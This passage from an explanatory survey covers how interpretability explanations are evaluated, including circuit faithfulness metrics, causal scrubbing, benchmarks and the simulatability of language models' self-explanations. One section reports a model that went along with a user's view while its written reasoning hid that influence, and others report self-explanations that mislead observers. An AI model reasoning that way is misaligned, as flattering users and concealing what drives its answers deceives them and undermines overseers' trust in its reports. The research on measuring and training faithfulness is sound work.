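A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the correct name, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's. But removing random sets of heads or whole groups of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

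The third criterion, minimality, checks whether the circuit includes unnecessary heads. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing v after removing K clearly changes the circuit's score. Every head passed, but for some the change was only about 1% of the full model's score.

Wang and colleagues then used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the general account, though the researchers concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

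Checking completeness takes a lot of computation, and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses a simpler test. It points out that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, but not how much the intact model depends on that circuit. Its "kill" score measures the damage from patching only the circuit. A score of 1 means that this does as much damage as patching everything.

### Choosing what replaces the rest

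Most later work puts faithfulness on a common scale:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

A circuit that does no better than a fully ablated model gets 0, and one that matches the full model gets 1. Both the circuit score and the fully ablated score depend on what the researcher substitutes for the ablated activations.

Suppose a model has two components, A and B. A encodes which name is repeated, and B signals that a name should come next. The model's score is A × (1 + B). On the test sentence, A is 2 and B is 3. Across the reference sentences, A averages 0.5 and B is always 3. The proposed circuit contains only A.

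| Ablation | Full model | Everything ablated | Circuit only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 100% |
| Zero | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 25% |

Mean ablation keeps B at its average value, so B still contributes to the circuit's output. Zero ablation removes that contribution. The mean-ablation score is the right one for a claim about how the model chooses between two names, and the zero-ablation score is right for a claim about how it produces a name at all.

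Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much such choices matter for published circuits. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit as a percentage of the full model's score, without subtracting the fully ablated score. The circuit scored lower when they patched in activations from other sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only at specified ones. It scored higher when they averaged over a larger set of reference sentences.

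Cutting individual connections (edges) instead of whole heads also raised the score. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, but tested it by ablating heads. Testing the circuit in the way that best fits their description produced a median score well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit usually gave the correct name a bigger advantage than GPT-2 does.

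The faithfulness percentage also depends on whether researchers average the scores before or after dividing the circuit's score by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%, but averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. When the model's score on a sentence is close to zero, the percentage for that sentence can be absurd. Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands of percent. Researchers still average percentages. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) computes faithfulness for each pair of prompts, averages the results, and takes the smallest circuit that reaches 85%.

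The scores also vary with the form of the sentence. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit did better when the answer was the second name in the opening clause than when it was the first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for automatically found circuits in GPT-2, using a normalised scale on which a score below zero is worse than that of a model with everything ablated. A circuit found on sentences with the answer first scored −0.12 on sentences of that kind and 0.20 on sentences with the answer second. A circuit found on sentences with the answer second scored −0.25 when the answer came first and 0.12 when it came second.

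Testing a circuit at the wrong level of detail can produce very large errors. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. They scored each circuit once with only the edges an algorithm had selected, and once with every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge, which they describe as closer to common practice. The looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a high score on it may be weak evidence about the edges in the diagram.

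Patching from another prompt can push the model towards a wrong answer. One published circuit is for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. With everything mean-ablated, the model is right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. With everything patched from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it is never right, because the patch supplies the other athlete's sport. The circuit also scored zero under this patch. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

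Miller and colleagues settled one such disagreement exactly, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The correct circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under patching from another input, which preserves it. An earlier study had used patching to find circuits but scored them against the correct circuit for zero ablation, so three search algorithms appeared to make mistakes. All three scored perfectly when compared with the correct circuit for patching.

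They conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful when reported with the ablation used, but comparisons between percentages from different papers are mostly worthless. Some researchers now report several kinds of score together. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, rates circuits on six measures, including whether the search finds a similar circuit on a new sample of data.

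### Statistical tests of circuits

A score of 87% doesn't say whether the missing 13% matters, or how well an arbitrary circuit would have done. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal criteria into three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts, within 10 percentage points.
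- Independence: after the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

The three tests were run on six circuits. The two from compiled transformers passed all three. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed independence and minality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did GPT-2's circuit for finishing phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

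The equivalence test does not account for the size of the differences between the circuit and the model. A circuit that is very slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no clear discrepancy, which is more likely when there is little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests would miss a real discrepancy.

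The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. About half of the edges in the year circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed without reducing faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier result that every head matters, because a useful head can have useless connections, and Wang and colleagues could remove other heads before testing each one.

The indirect-object and year circuits did better when compared with random circuits. They were more faithful than most random circuits, even those containing 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size still omits a tenth of the edges, probably including some essential ones. So the two circuits pick out important parts of GPT-2, even though they are neither complete nor minimal.

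When the ablation used patches from altered prompts, removing either of these circuits did more damage than removing the entire model. This anomaly disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit by. This is also a reason to be cautious about the kill score.

### Causal scrubbing

All these tests check which parts belong to the circuit, not whether the description of what each part does is correct. If a researcher replaced the description of every head in the indirect-object circuit with a random one, the circuit's faithfulness would still be 87%.

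Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) also tests descriptions of what the components represent. If a component represents only whether a number is greater than 3, its activation on 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on 8. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps the hypothesis allows at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains. It is a much stricter version of the interchange interventions used on single components.

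The post illustrates this with a model that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D outputs "true" if either does. A further component, C, doesn't matter, and neither does the third number. Here is one round, with invented inputs:

1. Choose an input, say (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is "true".
2. Replace it with another input on which D should also be true, say (2, 9, 1).
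3. On the new input A should be false, so take the first number from some input where it is 3 or less, say 1. B should be true, so take the second number from an input where it is greater than 3, say 5.
4. Fill in the numbers that shouldn't matter from random inputs. A might run on (1, 9, 4) and B on (0, 5, 6).
5. Run C on any random input.
6. Feed the three activations into D and compare its output with the answer for (5, 6, 7).

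If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "true", even though its parts were all run on different inputs. The researcher repeats the test many times. The published experiments report results on a scale where 100% means the model's loss is as low as usual and 0% means it is as high as with shuffled answers.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, first tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The researchers also tested versions that specified where the heads get their information. The model kept 88% of its performance with this detail added for the first two heads, 84% with it added for the third head, and 72% with it added for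 all three. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, with up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so it has more chances to be wrong.

The method revealed a more serious error in the standard account of how models continue repeated text, which is based on the pair of attention heads described earlier. In a two-layer model, the swaps this account allowed preserved only 35% of the performance. The researchers then revised the account to let the later head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information through from the first layer, and treat three first-layer heads as a special case. This raised the figure to 86%. Any change that let more information through would have produced some of this gain, because it rules out swaps that might reduce performance.

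A hypothesis can pass even if it specifies almost nothing about how the model works internally. Suppose someone claims only that the number model as a whole computes whether either of the first two numbers exceeds 3. The only swaps allowed are between whole inputs with the same answer, so any accurate model scores 100%. Researchers therefore need to report how specific a hypothesis was along with its score.

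Specific hypotheses can also pass when they shouldn't. Suppose a rule of thumb adds 4 to the model's score, a second mechanism adds 1, and a third counteracts the rule of thumb, subtracting 1. A hypothesis that mentions only the rule of thumb may recover the full 4 because the other two effects cancel. Scrubbing can also remove noise. If two components carry the same random disturbance with a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. If scrubbing draws the two activations from unrelated inputs, the variance falls to 2, so the scrubbed model may do better than it should. And if two properties always occur together in the data, swapping activations can't reveal which one a component represents.

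Redwood Research suggests having an opponent add whatever detail to the hypothesis changes its score most. The opponent can then add anything important that the hypothesis left out.

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later commented that he still considered this the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. But he described the main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the group to abandon the field a few months later. In his view, the method makes explanations look bad because they are bad, and nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Another commenter replied that researchers had since used the method on very small models with decent success. Both can be right, and together their comments suggest that the problem is more with the explanations of larger models than with the test.

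### Building a replacement

Another way to test an account of a component is to build a replacement from it. In 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this for the neurons that detect curves in an image-recognition network. They set the weights by hand, following their account of how the network assembles curves from simpler shapes, and put the artificial neurons in place of the trained ones. This test requires a precise account, because every weight needs a value. But a working replacement shows only that the account describes one way to do the component's job, which may not be how the trained network does it.

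Nobody can write a language model's weights by hand, so in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a replacement for the model's MLPs. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features like those of an SAE. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

The first check is to run the model with the transcoder in place and compare its most likely next token with the original model's. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder gave the same token on 50% of prompts, so the features alone don't reproduce the answer on the other half. This rate is lower than it would be on ordinary text, because the researchers kept only prompts on which the model was right but less than 80% confident.

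To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms for whatever the features miss and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The corrections guarantee that the output matches the model's exactly, so the match is not evidence for the features. The researchers draw the result as a graph in which each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections. They score each graph by how much of the influence on the output runs through features instead of corrections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

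The graph could still describe a different mechanism from the one the model uses. To test this, the researchers push the original model's activations along a feature's direction and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In one example, the model completes the acronym for an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", and the graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the letters D, A and G. Across prompts, the changes were generally in the direction the graphs predicted, with some deviations. Outside researchers can run such checks with the open-source package *circuit-tracer*.

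Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. They therefore can't explain the main step in the indirect-object task, which is attending to the right name.

### A common benchmark

To compare methods for finding circuits, researchers need to test them on the same tasks with the same ablations. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed altered version, which supplies the activations for patching.

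The benchmark measures normalised faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plots it against size. Two scores summarise the curve. The circuit performance ratio is the area under it, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that outperform the model. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so any departure from the model's behaviour increases it, and 0 is best. The benchmark separates the two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for both aims.

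Random circuits have a distance of about 0.7. The best method overall, EAP-IG, scored between 0.00 and 0.22, depending on the model and task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced it as a fast way to estimate the effect of patching each edge. EAP-IG measures the effect of a small change at several points between the original and patched values, because measuring only at the starting point can be misleading when the response is flat there. Actually patching each edge was sometimes much worse, scoring 0.49 against EAP-IG's 0.02 for indirect objects in a small Qwen model. The researchers used fewer examples for this slower method, and testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many at once.

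The distance barely reflects how well a method does on small circuits, because it is an area in which each range of circuit sizes counts in proportion to its width. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's behaviour with up to 2% of the edges, and all of it from 5% onwards, would have a distance of only about 0.03. This is a problem because people have some hope of understanding only the smallest circuits.

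A second part of the benchmark uses interchange intervention accuracy to compare ways of finding a variable inside a model, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For that variable in the science questions, DAS averaged 76% across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 63% for selecting from the model's ordinary activations and 54% for selecting from SAE features. Over all the tasks, SAE features were no better than ordinary activations. DAS trains on the variable in question, which gives it an advantage but also lets it exaggerate effects. Selecting from ordinary activations also involves training on the variable, so it is fairer to compare that method with selecting from SAE features.

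### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A benchmark that rewards faithfulness assumes that the more faithful of two circuits is better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this assumption on pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the model's. The better circuit in each pair was the one that more often gave the right kind of answer on new prompts, which for most tasks meant the model's own answer.

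One study ran four automatic search methods on four tasks in pretrained language models and compared pairs of circuits found by the same method. When faithfulness was computed with patches from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Two other ways of computing faithfulness did about as badly.

These errors were usually small. In the misranked pairs, the circuit rated more faithful matched the model's answers only one or two percentage points less often than the other. Some disagreement is also legitimate, because a circuit can be closer to the model's probabilities overall and still flip a few answers that were nearly tied. The larger failures came from other ablations. When the researchers made small and large random edits to the published year circuit, ranking by faithfulness got 4% of pairs wrong with patches and 53% wrong with zero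 ablation, where the average gap was about 26 points. But they always counted answers using patches, so much of that increase reflects Miller and colleagues' point that circuits that do well under one ablation may do badly under another.

The published circuits are also an unreliable standard for judging other circuits. The Python documentation circuit gave the same answer as the model only 34% of the time, while one search method found circuits of the same size that averaged 37%.

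Geng and colleagues suspect that the ablation disturbs the parts it leaves in place. The circuit's components still receive input from outside, and that input now comes from the wrong prompt. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original signals, keeping both circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 random sets of signals for each pair, and in 96 cases they found a set that made faithfulness favour the better circuit, on new prompts as well. Success on new prompts shows that these sets weren't fitted to particular examples, but it doesn't show that restoring the same signals would preserve rankings that were already correct.

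In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the signals (typically 17 connections into a single component) was enough. A researcher could reasonably add those connections to the circuit or treat them as background that the circuit needs to work.

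## Predicting the model's answers with and without an explanation

Running a circuit on its own shows whether the listed components can produce the model's answers, but not whether someone who has read the explanation could predict them. Researchers call a model simulatable if an observer can predict its output on new inputs, and they judge an explanation by how much it improves those predictions. The observer doesn't need to look inside the model, so the test also works on explanations that mention no components, such as the reasons a language model gives for its own answers.

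### Two kinds of simulation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tasks for human observers. In forward simulation, the observer receives an input and an explanation, and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the observer receives an input, the model's output and an explanation, and works out what would have to change to get a different output from the model.

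Later researchers mostly reversed the second task by altering the input themselves and asking the observer to predict the new output, which is easier to do on a large scale. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and the explanation attributes the rejection to the applicant's short employment history. The observer might see the same application with ten years of employment instead of one, and predict whether the model approves it.

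### What the explanation adds

An observer's accuracy means little without a baseline. Here are invented results for explanations of two loan models:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 94% of applications | 94% | 95% | 1 point |
| Approves 50% of applications | 60% | 75% | 15 points |

Uplift, the gain in prediction accuracy from having the explanation, ranks the two explanations correctly. Anyone who always guesses "approve" is right about the first model 94% of the time, so its explanation contributed almost nothing, yet accuracy alone ranks it far above the second.

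An explanation can still raise uplift simply by giving away the model's answer. Suppose an observer correctly predicts the model's answers to 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions without explanations, and every explanation ends with "so the answer is yes" or "so the answer is no". With the explanations, the observer gets all 100 right, an uplift of 40 points, even if every reason given is false. Deleting the last sentence may not help, because the reasons often imply the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score that controls for such leaks. A simpler precaution is to test the observer on inputs other than the one explained.

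A model often gives the same answer to an altered input as to the original, so an observer who knows the original answer can already make a good guess. The baseline observer, who gets no explanation, must therefore also know the original answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this in two phases. The observer first sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and predicts the model's new answer. The second phase adds only the explanation.

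### A test with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to isolate the effect of explanations on human predictions in this way. Their participants were 32 undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics, who made 2,166 predictions about small neural networks. Some of the networks judged whether film reviews were positive, and others used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The study compared five kinds of explanation:

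- LIME approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum, and lists the words or facts with the largest weights.
- Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always gives the same output.
- Prototype shows the stored example that the input most resembles, and needs a model built to classify by resemblance.
- Decision boundary shows a series of small edits that ends by changing the output.
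- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output on an edited version, first without the explanation and then with it. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't predict its outputs just by working out the correct answers. Half of the edits left the output unchanged.

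The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns group the predictions by type of data, and the last two group the same predictions by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
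| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Baseline accuracy was between 63% and 71%. Only LIME's gain on census data and Prototype's gain on counterfactuals were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study can't rule out useful gains from the other methods.

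In one case where participants often predicted wrongly, the model had rated a review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model's output switched to negative. Anchor describes what happens when the word is present, so it didn't indicate what would happen without it. Across all the methods, participants got only 7 of 13 predictions right for this item after seeing an explanation.

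Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. They gave Composite some of the highest ratings, although it didn't clearly improve their predictions. On film reviews, the difference in accuracy between explanations rated 4 and those rated 5 could be anywhere from −2.9 to +5.2 points. This range is too wide to show that ratings are useless, but it doesn't support using them in place of a prediction test.

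### Explanations that language models write

When a language model explains an answer in plain English, any general reason it gives should apply to other questions too. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Yanda Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 match the expectations their explanations create.

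For each explanation, a language model wrote related questions. Observers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and they could decide that it did not. Two scores summarise the results:

precision = questions where the model gave the implied answer / questions with an implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions with an implied answer

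Generality is needed because a very narrow explanation could have perfect precision on a few nearly identical questions. Hase and Bansal had dealt with this problem by making participants predict every output.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people in a mostly Muslim country seldom eat pork. This sensible explanation led readers to expect that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, it said it wasn't.

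On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer or explained the answer afterwards. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, precision ranged from 85% to 93%. When Chen and colleagues forced models to justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can identify badly wrong explanations.

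Precision had almost no correlation (0.01 to 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations. The raters' scores correlated with one another at nearly 0.4, which is modest but far higher. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that ratings can't measure faithfulness. The true correlation between precision and plausibility may be somewhat higher, because each explanation's precision is a noisy estimate from a small number of questions.

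A precision of 80% is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well observers would do without the explanations. GPT-4 answers many factual questions correctly, so a well-informed person could predict many of its answers unaided.

### A measured gain from self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. The tasks included diagnosing heart disease, predicting whether an employee will leave, and deciding which of two groups a vehicle should hit.

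For each altered input, they used another case from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. For example, the second patient might be ten years older and have a different type of chest pain. This avoids the implausible wording of Hase and Bansal's edited reviews and lets two features change together. The final set had 7,000 pairs of questions. Five language models, four of which were also among the 18 under test, acted as observers and predicted each answer with and without the explanation.

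The main score is uplift as a share of the largest uplift possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. The normalised gain, which is the share of errors removed, is therefore 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%. Across the 18 models, the uplift ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the normalised gain from 11% to 37%. The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not do consistently better.

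Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect observer could reach a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

The averages also combine tasks with very different scores, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% on the dilemmas, meaning that observers predicted its answers less accurately with its explanations than without them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved, again killing the men.

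Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and up to 15% for the smallest. These figures can include cases where the observers were already wrong before reading the explanation, and without explanations they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some of these explanations may therefore have failed to correct an existing error rather than caused a new one.

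A positive gain also doesn't establish that the model reported its own reasons, because any sensible explanation of the same answer might have helped. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
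| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations improved predictions more than an outside model's did, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the outside model's explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, presumably because models tend to rely on similar considerations when they reach the same answer. Most of the gain is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can report on its own workings.

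### Where the decision changes

Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task asks for a change that would alter the output. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave this task to the models themselves. A model might predict that a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, and then explain that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. The researchers checked such claims by giving the altered case to the same model in a fresh conversation.

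They used three small datasets, each containing every combination of values for two to four features. They collected a model's answer to every case so that they could find the smallest change that actually altered its prediction.

When seven models only had to suggest a change that would alter the prediction, they nearly always succeeded. On income prediction, 97% of their suggestions worked. But many changes were far larger than necessary, so they explained little about the original prediction. To turn a cheap house into one worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases.

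The researchers then told the models to make the smallest change that would work. On income prediction, the success rate fell from 97% to 36% because the models usually changed too little. Across all three datasets, the models found a smallest working change only 15% of the time.

Prompt wording doesn't account for the failures. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were stable under rewording, and 91% of its failed suggestions still failed in all 50 versions of the prompt. Difficult arithmetic doesn't account for them either, at least for o3, which always picked the closest of four cases in a separate test. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) also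 found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactual explanations.

These results are compatible with the positive gains of 2026. An explanation that mentions high blood pressure helps an observer predict what happens when blood pressure falls a long way, even if the model can't identify the value at which its answer changes. Self-explanations seem to convey roughly which features matter and in which direction. They are much less reliable for cases near the decision boundary, where a patient or loan applicant would most want to know what to change.

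### Training models to explain themselves

If uplift measures the quality of an explanation, developers can also train models to increase uplift. Hase and Potts (2026) did this for chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They rewarded reasoning that let a second language model predict the first model's answer to an altered question.

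In one setting, the question contained a hint, such as the user's own opinion or a supposed answer key. The observer read the model's reasoning and predicted how the model would answer the same question without the hint. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with a user that eating her husband's last donut was acceptable, and its reasoning didn't mention her opinion as an influence. After training, it first supported the opposite answer in its reasoning, then wrote that it would adjust to match her view. The training aimed only to make the model's reasoning show when it had followed a hint, not to stop it from following hints.

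On planted hints, the score rose by 35 points. In the other setting, a language model wrote more general variations of each question, and the observer's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The two figures use different scales. For hints, Hase and Potts used

G = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

Suppose a hint changes 20 answers out of 100. Before training, the observer detects 4 of the 20 and raises no false alarms. Its accuracy is 84%, and G is √(0.2 × 1), or 45%. If it detects 16 after training, accuracy rises by 12 points to 96%, while G rises by 44 points to 89%. The contrast between the two settings is therefore smaller than 35 against 2, though still large.

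To find out where the gains came from, Hase and Potts compared this observer with one that saw the model's original answer but not its reasoning. For planted hints, the second observer hardly improved, so the gains came from better reasoning. For general variations, this was true on only two of four datasets. On the other two, both observers improved because training had made the model's answers more consistent. Without the second observer, the gains on those two datasets would have looked like the result of better explanations, even though the reasoning contributed nothing to them.

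The improvement on hints carried over to kinds of hint the model had not seen in training. It hardly extended to hints against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Training on hints didn't transfer to general variations either. The models may have learned to mention certain kinds of influence without getting much better at describing how they reach answers.

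### How the observer changes the score

The same explanation can be worth more to one observer than to another. These are the results for the five observers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

| Observer | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
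| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The better observers gained less from the explanations, even after normalisation, because they could already infer more from the original answer. The observers agreed fairly well on which models' self-explanations were best, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single percentage.

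Some of the gain came from correcting a bias in the observers. When the model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. Telling the observer that answers seldom change might have produced part of this improvement. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the opposite bias in their observers, who tended to repeat the model's original answer but did so less often when given explanations. In that study, explanations improved predictions by both people and language models, but the size of the effect depended on who was predicting.

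A trained program can stand in for human observers, but it may be much better at the task. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained one to repeat the forward test on census data. After 16 training examples, the program was right 82% of the time without explanations, 89% with Anchor and 94% with LIME. People were right 71%, 76% and 82% of the time. The three conditions ranked in the same order for both, but with more training the program reached 100% with LIME. It received the explanation of the case it had to predict, and LIME's weights nearly add up to the model's output, so its perfect score may come from leakage that people couldn't exploit.

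### How the altered questions change the score

A small change to the original case usually leaves the model's answer unchanged, while a large one may test something other than the explanation. Suppose a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know how much the model would say the bill weighs. A wrong prediction could be due to a gap in the model's knowledge. Mayne and colleagues found that the normalised gain fell steadily as they allowed more features to differ from the original case.

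The results also depend on how the test questions are selected. Chen and colleagues generated questions to suit each explanation, so they tested different explanations on different questions. Hase and Potts kept only general variations on which the model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer. This makes it harder for the observer to predict the model's answer by simply giving its own, but their 2-point gain was therefore measured on unusually surprising behaviour. When Mayne and colleagues used a language model to alter questions about social stereotypes, they measured gains of only 9% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. The subject and the method of alteration both changed, so the fall can't be attributed to either alone.

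The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest gain of the 18 models when observers knew its original answer, but the highest in a comparison of the Qwen models where the baseline observers did not know it. The model gave almost the same answer to every case, so observers who knew the original answer needed little else to predict the others.

Open-ended text is harder to predict because an explanation rarely implies one exact output. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) has the observer infer a set of possible outputs, and counts the prediction as correct if the real output is in that set. An observer who rules out very little would nearly always be correct, so the paper uses only cases where the explanation narrows the possibilities considerably.

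### Turning the explanation into a predictor

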